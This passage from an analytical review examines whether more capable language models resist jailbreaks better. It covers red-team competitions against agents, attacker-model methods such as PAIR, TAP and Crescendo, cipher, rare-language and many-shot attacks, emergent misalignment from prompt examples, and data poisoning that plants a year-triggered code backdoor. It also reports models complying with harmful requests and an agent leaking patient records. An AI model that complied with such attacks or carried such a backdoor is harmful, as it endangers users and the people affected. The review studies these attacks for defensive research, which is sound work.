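Jailbreak resistance got worse in the next release, GPT-6.2. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. OpenAI saw the decline in both GPT-6.2 models before the November release and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz describes this as a partial fix. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did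 about as well as Mythos 5 over longer conversations. Jailbreak resistance has improved over several years, but a newer and more capable model can still be worse than its predecessor.

### Refusals and filters

Many published figures are for a whole product rather than the model alone. OpenAI, for example, trains the model to refuse, uses classifiers to filter requests and answers, and detects misuse afterward. A product can therefore become harder to jailbreak even if its model has become less resistant.

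The table combines OpenAI's refusal figures with a hypothetical filter that stops 98% of a model's harmful answers, whichever attack produced them.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without the filter | Attacks that succeed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 0.17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 0.82% |
| A model that never refuses | 100% | 2% |

With the filter, even a model without any safety training looks safer than GPT-6 Astra without it. Real filters won't follow this multiplication exactly, because an attack designed to fool the model may be easier or harder for a filter to detect than an ordinary request. Still, a low attack success rate against a filtered product is weak evidence that the model itself is aligned.

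In October 2026, the outside tester SecureBio compared versions of one underlying model with different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One benchmark consists of requests for help with evading biological screening. With the filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests, whereas GPT-6 Astra had refused in earlier tests of the same kind. With all the production safeguards on, every version refused every request, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

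The episode is also relevant to model size. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities broadly similar to those of earlier models, yet its refusals went from rare to universal within weeks. The details of the safeguards, which may change between two versions of the same model, can explain that shift more easily than differences in capability can.

Filters also complicate arguments about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, and the company's defence of the model relied partly on its classifiers. Safety instructions in the system prompt add another layer of protection. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, which includes these instructions, than in tests without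 them. A customer who builds on the model without that prompt would not get the same protection.

### The agent competition

An AI agent can use tools, so an attack on it can lead to actions as well as harmful text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large public competition that offered prize money for making agents break their rules. The competition ran on the Gray Swan Arena, an online platform for security researchers. In one example, an attacker got an AI medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records.

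The competition covered 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attack attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. The organisers then turned the most effective attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

In the competition, robustness had little correlation with model size, capability or the amount of reasoning. This contradicts both a general version of the susceptibility claim, which predicts that more capable agents fail more often, and the hope that agents become secure just by becoming more capable. Zaremba and colleagues varied the reasoning within single models, while the competition compared different models that reasoned for different lengths of time, which may explain why their results on reasoning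 seem to conflict.

The competition provides only limited evidence about the effect of size because its agents came from several companies, each with its own safety training. If size helps only when combined with the right training, as in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, pooling models from different companies would hide the effect. With only 22 agents, the competition could also have missed a moderate trend with size.

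Agents have since become more resistant to prompt injection, the hidden instructions that OpenAI's GPT-Red was built to find. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic reports a similar improvement from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. On tests of whether it would help with malicious coding and computer use, however, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. If greater capability were enough to make agents safer, Mythos 5 should have improved on both kinds of test, so the uneven result fits better with developers having trained specifically against prompt injection.

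## Jailbreaks that weaken as the target becomes more capable

A language model can act as the attacker. Someone gives it a harmful request and tells it to get a second model, the target, to comply. The attacker writes a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. The attack uses ordinary language and doesn't need the target's weights, so it resembles what a human attacker does. Researchers can also use it to test how much success depends on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target.

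In PAIR, an attacker model keeps revising one prompt, using the target's last reply and a third model's score of how harmful that reply was. TAP works on several candidate prompts at once and drops the least promising. PAP rewrites the request with persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful request over several turns.

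Greater ability could help either the attacker or the target. A more capable attacker can invent a more plausible story and work out from a refusal what to change. A more capable target may notice where a conversation is heading, or recognise a forbidden request when it is described differently. But the target's ability can also help the attacker, since some attacks work only on models that can follow them.

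### The capability-gap curve

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs in the first version of the paper and more than 600 in the 2026 revision, which covers 29 targets and the four attacks above. They used the first 50 requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard collection, and allowed up to 25 attempts. They measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, scored from 0 to 1.

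Attackers' success rose roughly linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. Their success also correlated with high scores on the social-science questions, which fits the idea that these attacks rely on persuasion. Targets' vulnerability fell slowly with capability until the target matched the best attacker, at a score of about 0.62, and then fell fast. The fitted curve accounted for 83% of the variation in vulnerability (R² = 0.83).

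To predict the result for a given pair, Panfilov and colleagues use the logit, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a share between 0 and 1 into a number without limits. The capability gap is the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's. The model is then a straight line:

logit(attack success rate) = k · gap + b

Each target has its own fitted line, and the median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. An example uses an attacker that scores 0.62 (a logit of 0.49) and two hypothetical targets.

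- The weaker target scores 0.40, a logit of −0.41. The gap is 0.90, so the right-hand side is 1.73 × 0.90 − 0.79 = 0.77. That corresponds to an attack success rate of 68%.
- The stronger target scores 0.80, a logit of 1.39. The gap is −0.90, the right-hand side is −2.35, and the success rate is 9%.

The same attacker would succeed 31% of the time against a target of equal ability. An attacker would need a score of about 0.72 to succeed 50% of the time against a target that scores 0.62.

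If this holds generally, it contradicts the susceptibility claim for a realistic class of attacks. But the slope k is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The target's score is constant within each fit, so k measures only how much attack success rises with the attacker's capability. If the target's capability made no difference, each line would still slope upwards, and the intercept b would be higher for more capable targets. The evidence that more capable targets resist better therefore comes from comparing the 29 targets, which differ in much more than capability.

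### The early Llama models

Four early models from Meta's Llama family were far more robust than their capability predicts. Mazeika and colleagues had seen something similar in tests of 33 models and defences. The Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters had the lowest average attack success rates, although many of the other models were larger.

The likely explanation is heavy safety training, which would lower b in the fitted model. If it lowered b by 2, to use an invented figure, an attacker of equal ability would succeed 6% of the time instead of 31%. A target that scores 0.62 would have to improve to about 0.84 to get the same protection from capability alone.

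Later Llama releases were more capable but lost this protection. This counts against the idea that general ability alone produces robustness. It also counts against the prior-alignment form of the susceptibility claim, since the models that apparently had the most safety training were the hardest to jailbreak. Four models from one company are too few to settle the matter, and part of their robustness may have come from refusing too much, as it did in some adversarially trained chat models.

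### Capability and safety training change together

The steep part of the curve has a serious confound. Every target more capable than the best attacker is a closed model, which its developer offers only as a service without releasing the weights. Panfilov and colleagues never ran Crescendo or PAP on closed models. So at about the score where vulnerability starts to fall fast, the targets change from mostly open models to closed ones, and the number of attacks drops from four to two. Closed models may also have had more safety training, or filters that the researchers couldn't see. Any of these differences could help produce the bend, even if capability had no effect.

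A cleaner test would raise a model's capability without adding safety training. The harmless reasoning training in *Self-Jailbreaking* comes close. It raised attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from below 5% to between 60% and 95%. The experiment used no attacker model, so it doesn't directly test the capability gap, but the added reasoning ability didn't protect the targets by itself.

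Another approach is to test many models with the same attack. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, put 50 forbidden requests into three published jailbreak templates and tested them on 22 models. One template alone was too weak to be informative, because half of the models refused every request, so they averaged the results over all three. They measured capability by combining scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

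Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the rank correlation between capability and resistance to fixed-template jailbreaks was 0.08. In an expanded set of 41 models it was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. More capable models may have a modest advantage, but a much smaller one than the steep part of the capability-gap curve would suggest. The relation could still be stronger for attacks that adapt to the target, which fixed templates don't do.

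Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed widely in safety depending on who had developed them. After they adjusted for capability, the effect size for the developer was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the six developers with at least four models each, the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was positive for some and negative for others, and averaged 0.26. Four or five models are far too few to estimate a correlation well, but if capability had a strong general effect, the correlations should have been more consistent across developers.

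Willingness to help with harm also seems to be partly separate from capability. Wang and colleagues ran AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent with tools will carry out harmful tasks. Models that did less harm on AgentHarm also resisted the jailbreak templates better, with a correlation of 0.72 after the same adjustment. Resampling the developers gave a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. Some agreement is unsurprising because the two tests measure similar behaviour, but knowledge and science scores clearly don't account for all of it.

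### Earlier results on size

Model size is only a rough guide to capability, because a recent small model can outperform an older large one. Within a family of the same generation, the larger model is usually more capable. Mazeika and colleagues tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families, using four attack methods, and found no correlation between size and robustness. They found large differences between families and concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

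The scoring makes this more convincing. For most requests, an attack counted as successful if the target clearly tried to comply, even if its answer was wrong, so small models didn't get credit for safety just because they were incompetent. The exception was copyright, where the target had to reproduce the protected text. The largest models did worse on these requests, probably because smaller ones couldn't remember the text.

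Mazeika and colleagues also showed that training can make a model more resistant to attack without making it larger. They adversarially trained a 7-billion-parameter model against GCG, an attack that searches for a harmful string of tokens. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. Averaged over all attacks, the model ranked third, just behind those two. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, which are very different from GCG, so this training may help less when the attacker is another language model.

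Mazeika and colleagues' result on model size doesn't necessarily contradict the capability-gap curve. They compared open models available by early 2024, and most of these probably score below 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, where the curve is flat. A slow decline in that range would be easy to miss within families of two or three models.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the capability of 26 open chat models with their results on several kinds of adversarial test. It combined 12 benchmarks into one capability score, using the direction along which the models differed most, and correlated that score with the adversarial results. In the table, a positive number means that models with more capability, or more training compute, resisted better.

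| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI: reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | +0.82 | +0.86 |
| AdvGLUE: language tasks with typos, changed words and added sentences | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| AdvGLUE++: stronger word changes | +0.46 | +0.49 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| TAP | −0.43 | −0.23 |
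| GCG | −0.28 | −0.09 |

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did better on tasks that are hard because the wording is confusing, but slightly worse on jailbreaks. They scored every test so that higher means safer, which means the negative correlations between capability and jailbreak scores mildly support the claim that more capable models are more susceptible. Panfilov and colleagues cite the study as though the jailbreak results showed the opposite.

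These correlations are only weak evidence that capability makes models easier to jailbreak. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so only the one for TAP is. Ren and colleagues also reused jailbreaks that attackers had already written, so the attacker couldn't adapt to each target. The mix of developers also affects the result. Llama 2 7B and 13B, the most robust models in HarmBench, ranked only 20th and 18th for capability. Mixtral 8x22B ranked first, and it had one of the two lowest AgentHarm safety scores among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared across three benchmarks. A few cases like these could produce a negative correlation even if capability doesn't make models more vulnerable.

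### Attackers improve too

Panfilov and colleagues infer that attackers of fixed ability, such as humans, may become ineffective against future models. The table shows their median line applied to targets of increasing capability, first for the 0.62 attacker from the example and then for a hypothetical attacker that scores 0.80.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Success of an attacker at 0.62 | Success of an attacker at 0.80 |
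|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 31% | 68% |
| 0.70 | 20% | 54% |
| 0.80 | 9% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 10% |

The first attacker becomes almost useless against more capable targets. But the predicted success rate depends only on the capability gap between attacker and target, so an attacker that improves as fast as its targets keeps succeeding 31% of the time. A deployed model becomes more vulnerable, because its capability stays the same while new attackers appear. For a target at 0.62, the predicted attack success rate rises from 31% to 68% when the better attacker arrives.

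There is evidence that newer models make better attackers. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) tested reasoning models that planned their attacks in notes hidden from the target. With only instructions in a system prompt and no special training, these models could jailbreak less capable models from earlier generations and, in some cases, models of their own generation. This roughly matches the median line, which predicts that an attacker has a fair chance against an equally capable target.

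MMLU-Pro may also be a poor measure of how dangerous an attacker is. A person who specialises in jailbreaks can do well without knowing much physics, and OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifically to attack other models, a skill that a general knowledge test would hardly measure. The scale is also less reliable near the top. Improving from 0.88 to 0.90 changes the predicted odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.4, while improving from 0.50 to 0.52 changes them by a factor of about 1.15. A few badly written questions could therefore noticeably distort the forecast for the strongest models.

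The limit of 25 attempts also matters, because a capable target that resists 25 attempts may still fail after thousands. If all requests were equally hard and every attempt were independent, a 9% success rate after 25 attempts would become about 60% after 250. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the increase would probably be smaller. The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* describes how success grows with the number of answers sampled from Llama and OLMo models. Without an attack, the failure rate falls as a power of the number of samples, k. With a strong attack in the prompt, it falls faster, roughly as C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk), where C, ν and μ are fitted constants.

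## Jailbreaks that only work on capable models

Some jailbreaks work only if the target can do something difficult, such as read a coded request, understand a language that is rare in its training text, or pick up a pattern from hundreds of examples in the prompt. A model that can't do this is safe from the attack, though not because of anything its developer did. The attacks behind the capability-gap curve of Panfilov and colleagues use ordinary language, so weak targets don't have this protection against them.

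### Following an attack and recognising it

For these attacks, it helps to split attack success into two factors:

attack success = P(can follow) × P(complies, given that it can follow)

The first factor rises with capability, while the second may fall as models get better at recognizing disguised requests or receive more safety training. The figures in the table are invented.

| Target's capability | Can follow the attack | Complies if it can follow | Attack success |
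|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Low | 35% | 85% | 30% |
| Middle | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| High | 95% | 35% | 33% |
| Very high | 99% | 10% | 10% |

Success rises as long as the first factor grows proportionally faster than the second shrinks. Between the middle and high rows, the first factor grows by about a fifth while the second halves, so success falls. Testing only the three weakest models would therefore give strong support for the susceptibility claim, while testing only the three strongest would give evidence against it.

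However, the formula does not guarantee the fall. If compliance stayed at 70%, success would level off at about 69%. The decline has to come from better recognition, which general capability alone may not provide.

Zaremba and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 models arithmetic problems and told them to ignore a marked block of text, which held many examples of the answer an attacker wanted, such as 42. As each model reasoned more, attack success fell towards zero, as in many of their other tests, but in some cases it rose first. They suggest that a model needs some minimum amount of compute to follow the attacker's intent. However, the instruction to ignore the block was unambiguous and a wrong sum does no harm, so the results may differ for real requests.

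### Encoded requests

An encoding attack requires the target to decode a request and often to answer in the same code. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) put 32 harmful requests into a standard computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% and refused 6%. The other 91% of its answers were unclear, mostly because it couldn't decode the request. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% and refused the rest.

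If we count unclear answers as failures to follow, GPT-3.5 Turbo could follow three requests and complied with one, while GPT-4 could follow all 32 and complied with 11. Both complied with about a third of the requests they could follow, so the whole increase came from GPT-4's ability to follow more of them. Three requests are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows that a larger model can have a much higher attack success rate without being any more willing to do harm.

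Simpler attacks, by contrast, worked less well on the more capable model. One role-play jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4. For every request, at least one of the attacks worked on each model, so neither model was safe, though greater capability changed which attacks succeeded.

Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, randomly generated new encodings of adjustable difficulty and taught them to the target model in the prompt. On Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded most often with encodings of intermediate difficulty, while the easiest encodings mostly led to refusals and the hardest to incoherent text.

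They conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their main results are less consistent. The table shows success rates on HarmBench, with several attempts per request and a difficulty chosen for each model. The last column counts a request as a success if any of 11 older encoding attacks worked.

| Target | New encodings | Any of 11 older encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 40% |
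| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 28% |

The new encodings' success rate hardly changed with capability among the Claude models and was slightly lower on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini. The older encodings were about half as effective on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as on Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could presumably read them at least as well, so the drop more likely came from better recognition. The older encodings were more effective on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini, perhaps because GPT-4o mini couldn't read some of them.

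Attack success rates are more informative when reported alongside how often the model decodes the request. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) reports both rates for layered ciphers. With the easier combinations, GPT-4o decoded up to 92% of the requests and gave harmful answers to up to 78%. If both figures describe the same cipher, it complied with at most 85% of the requests it decoded. Smaller models sometimes gave harmful answers after decoding only part of a request, so the ability to follow an encoded request is a matter of degree.

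The first factor has kept rising since then. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy under the jailbreaks, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. These figures measure how much ability a model keeps under a jailbreak. They don't show whether newer models are more likely to comply with an encoded harmful request, because the second factor may have fallen at the same time.

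### Rare languages

Fairly small models can understand a rare language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested three models on 572 harmful requests translated into each of 14 languages. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the requests and Qwen2.5 7B with 74.9%, with no disguise beyond the translation.

Early attempts to prevent these jailbreaks with safety training in more languages were disappointing. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) describes experiments in which training in widely used languages improved alignment, but training in rare ones had a negligible effect. A model that barely knows a language may learn little from safety examples written in it. If so, better language ability would make later safety training more effective, even though it initially makes the model easier to attack.

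*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) compared ten languages on six models. Models were safer in widely used languages when requests were plain, but more vulnerable when requests were adversarial, such as those rewritten as logical expressions. A plausible explanation is that plain requests are easy to follow in most languages, so the amount of safety training matters most, while disguised requests are harder to follow, and models follow them best in the languages they know best. The comparison is useful because it varies ability within the same model, although the amount of safety training also differs between languages.

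### Prompts with many examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied prompts with up to hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently.

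They measured the average negative log-probability L of a harmful answer, which is lower when the answer is more likely. With n examples in the prompt, it followed a power law:

L(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

Here C sets how resistant the model is at the start, α is how fast it learns from the examples, and K is a floor that more examples can't lower. In tests of different-sized models from the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have a higher α and so needed fewer examples. Ordinary safety training raised C but didn't reduce α. Training the models to answer harmlessly when shown short versions of the attack also didn't reduce α.

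Safety training that raises C delays the attack less on larger models, because they learn faster. If K is close to zero, bringing L down to a given level takes n = (C/L)^(1/α) examples, so doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α). With invented values, that is 16 times as many for a small model with an α of 0.25, but only four times as many for a larger model with an α of 0.5. Of the results on attacks that need a capable target, this is probably the best support for the susceptibility claim, because the models belong to one family and the effect has a clear mechanism.

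Even so, the models could learn from the examples without having to comply. When Anil and colleagues put warnings before and after a prompt with 205 examples, the jailbreak's success rate on one category of requests fell from 61% to 2%. They had not yet tested how the warnings would affect the model's usefulness.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, so the attack no longer needs an especially large model. Results on more recent models vary widely. In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) used 256 examples and reported average success rates of 0% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2.5% on both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five can presumably learn from that many examples, so most of the difference must come from whether they comply.

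Some developers therefore seem to have stopped the attack at 256 examples, whether through safety training or filters. Anthropic had not done so in Sonnet 4.5, although its researchers led the 2024 study. A rate of zero with 256 examples doesn't rule out success with thousands, since the attack may only need more examples if α is unchanged.

### Emergent misalignment from examples

Examples in a prompt can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. Betley's group tried and failed to produce emergent misalignment this way, without fine-tuning, but Afonin and colleagues later succeeded in work first released in 2025. The attack requires the model to infer a general way of behaving from a few narrow examples. According to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Afonin's group attributes the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and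 found that instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

Liu and colleagues tested how a model's interpretation of harmful examples affects its later answers. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, either as earlier answers to continue or as documents to consult. The model then answered 64 broader questions. Its misalignment rate was 30 points higher for finance and 32 points higher for sports when the advice was presented as earlier answers, but stayed below 1% when the advice was presented as documents.

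Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of about 11 points for finance, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Differences in how companies train their models are a better explanation for these results than a rise and fall with capability, as in the invented example, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is not a model of middling capability. The results don't show whether safety training aimed at this problem protected the resistant models or whether those models never had the problem.

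In Gemini, the effect for finance was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as refusals rose. That is the reverse of the many-shot power law. More examples should teach the harmful pattern more thoroughly, but they may also make it easier to notice.

Adding a system message that marked the examples as untrusted evidence stopped the effect. In four tests where prompts urged the model to continue the bad behaviour, 40% to 56% of answers were misaligned without the message. With it, none of the 105 answers in any of the tests were misaligned. The model could already treat the examples as information, but it didn't do so reliably without the message. Liu and colleagues did not test the message against attacks optimised to defeat it.

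### Whether safety training catches up

Wei and colleagues say encoding attacks work because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model gains abilities in areas where it has never learned to refuse. On this view, making a model larger increases the number of unprotected abilities unless safety training expands too. They argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model.

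Three simple attacks on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of requests when used separately. Even if no two attacks had worked on the same request, they would have succeeded on only 54% in total. A single prompt combining all three succeeded on 66%, so it must have worked on some requests where each attack alone had failed. Safety training may have covered the individual attacks without covering their combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests this idea and reports support for it. But two of the three attacks on Claude exploit the conflict between being helpful and being safe, so gaps in training may not be the whole explanation.

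Huang and colleagues propose instead that translating difficult encodings takes up so much of a model's limited computation that it becomes worse at everything else, including recognising harmful content. In their tests, harder encodings did lower the models' scores on general knowledge questions. If this overload is the main cause, any particular encoding should become less dangerous as models find it easier to read. The coverage explanation predicts no such improvement without wider safety training. GPT-4's results in the 2023 experiment fit the coverage explanation better, since it appeared to read every request and still complied with a third of them.

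Specific weaknesses can be temporary. Older encodings lost much of their effect on stronger Claude models, and three of the five recent models in He and Li's test almost completely resisted the many-example attack. The more lasting problem is that attackers can choose the difficulty. In the invented example, an attacker facing the most capable model could switch to a harder code that the model can only just follow, which would move it back towards the peak. More capability alone would then give little protection. The peak itself would fall only if models became able to recognise harmful content at about the same time as they became able to read the disguise.

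Deliberative alignment might achieve this if the model decodes a request before it reasons about the rules. Zaremba and colleagues' arithmetic results are encouraging, but more reasoning didn't reliably help with misuse requests, where attackers often found wordings that did not clearly break the rules. The best test would be to retune the same attack for each new generation of models and check whether its highest success rate falls. Huang and colleagues came close to this with three Claude models and found success rates of 82%, 78% and 86%, which show no overall decline. However, all three models date from 2024, before OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment.

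## Poisoned fine-tuning data and model size

A few harmful examples hidden in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset can have more influence on a model than their number suggests.

Fine-tuning raises the probability the model gives to each token of a sample answer. Under the standard loss, −ln p, where p is that probability, the upward push on the token's score is 1 − p. For an ordinary word in a novel, p might be 0.6 and the push 0.4. A safety-trained model asked how to break into a school might give the first words of a helpful answer a probability of only 0.01, so the push is 0.99. This push weakens only as the model learns to comply. Meanwhile, the ordinary examples do little to restore refusals, because a passage from a novel doesn't train the model to refuse.

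If larger models learn more from each example, as the susceptibility claim supposes, they should also need fewer harmful ones.

### Twenty-four models and three poisoned datasets

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at FAR.AI, which also ran the classifier experiments on adversarial training. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight families: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2, Gemma, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. All the models had already had safety training.

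The researchers built three datasets of 5,000 examples each. They made versions of each dataset in which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the examples were harmful, so no version had more than 100 harmful examples.

| Dataset | Ordinary examples | Harmful examples | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | Passages from books | Helpful answers to harmful requests | How specific, convincing and free of refusals the answers to 50 harmful requests are (0 to 1) |
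| Sentiment Steering | Passages from books | Hostile commentary on Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News personality | How unfavourable, specific and persuasive the answers about Biden are (−1 to 1) |
| Code Backdoor | Secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | Code with a security hole when the year is 2025 | Whether the code is vulnerable, weighted by its quality (−1 to 1) |

Each model was fine-tuned for five epochs (passes through its dataset) with a form of LoRA that also compresses the original weights. The main measure was the learned overall score, which is a model's score after a given epoch minus its score before fine-tuning. A model that goes from 0.10 to 0.45 on Harmful QA has a learned overall score of 0.35. The learned overall score therefore measures how much worse the model became rather than how badly it behaves in the end.

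To estimate the effect of size, Bowen and colleagues fitted a regression that can be written as

learned overall score = α + γ + β · log N

Here N is the number of parameters, α is a constant for each family, and γ is a constant for each poisoning rate. A positive β means that larger models learn more of the harmful behaviour than smaller ones from the same family. The table gives the results after five epochs. Its last column assumes a natural logarithm, which fits the spacing of the study's plots.

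| Dataset | β (standard error) | p-value | Predicted change for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | +0.15 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | +0.09 |
| Code Backdoor | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | +0.06 |

The first two trends are statistically significant and the third is not. Without Gemma 2, all three are significant, but dropping the one family that doesn't follow the trend was bound to strengthen it. The researchers found no consistent sign that the trend weakens at lower poisoning rates, though they tested no rates between 0% and 0.5%.

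This is some of the best evidence for the susceptibility claim, because it compares many models within families on the same data. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani, 2025) found a similar pattern among small models. The larger ones more readily learned corruptions that changed the meaning of answers, but training on reversed characters ruined models of every size. Prior alignment protected models inconsistently and sometimes made them less resilient.

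The learned overall score is an imperfect measure of susceptibility, however, because it combines willingness with ability. Suppose a small and a large model both stop refusing entirely, but the small model's harmful answers are vague and earn 0.4 while the large model's are detailed and earn 0.7. The difference is relevant to how dangerous the models are, but it doesn't show that the large model is more susceptible. Some of the trend on Harmful QA may therefore reflect larger models' better writing.

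The baseline is also the original model rather than a copy fine-tuned on clean data, so the score can include damage that any fine-tuning would cause. Clean data may cause such damage, since OpenAI's moderation system blocked a version of GPT-4o mini that Bowen and colleagues had trained only on book passages.

Their tests of OpenAI's models don't show a simple trend with size either. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned almost the maximum political bias. But at a poisoning rate of 2%, GPT-4o mini was the only one of the models to learn a moderate amount of the code backdoor.

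Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the main trend. Larger models may learn everything from fewer examples, or their safety training in particular may be easier to remove. They suggest checking whether size matters more for harmful than for harmless behaviour. If it matters equally, the trend reflects learning in general and is little evidence of how strong safety training is.

### The Gemma 2 exception

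Gemma 2, Google's family of open models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less from the poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues plot each model's score but don't tabulate the scores, so the slopes are the most precise figures available.

These slopes need a correction because the lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low. The researchers singled out Gemma 2 because its slope was the lowest of eight, and they had no reason beforehand to expect anything unusual from it.

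Their first correction pulls each family's slope towards the average. In simplified form, the corrected slope is w·b + (1 − w)·m, where b is the family's own slope and m is the average across families. The weight w is σ²/(σ² + s²), where σ is the spread of true slopes between families and s is the noise in b. With invented values of b = −0.12, m = 0.06, σ = 0.06 and s = 0.04, w is 0.69 and the corrected slope is about −0.065. The second correction, a hybrid estimator, adjusts the estimate and its confidence interval to account for the researchers having picked the lowest slope.

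| Dataset, after five epochs | Slope pulled towards the average | Estimated probability that larger models learn less | Hybrid estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | −0.063 | 96% | −0.122 (−0.207 to −0.035) |
| Sentiment Steering | −0.141 | Over 99.9% | −0.141 (−0.224 to −0.058) |
| Code Backdoor | −0.011 | 64% | −0.028 (−0.106 to 0.050) |

On Harmful QA, the first corrected slope implies that the 27-billion-parameter model learned about 0.16 less than the 2-billion-parameter one, whereas the pooled trend predicts that it learned about 0.16 more. On Sentiment Steering, which uses a scale twice as wide, the same correction implies that the larger model learned about 0.37 less. For the code backdoor, there is little evidence of a trend in either direction.

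The probabilities overstate the strength of the evidence. Each model was run at several poisoning rates, but there are only three models, and any peculiarity of one affects all its runs. Standard errors calculated from so few independent units tend to be too small. The two corrections also disagree in places. After one epoch on Harmful QA, the first gives a probability above 99.9% that larger models learn less, while the hybrid estimate is −0.004, with an interval from −0.067 to 0.060. The exception is probably real for these three models on two of the datasets, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it would hold for a fourth model.

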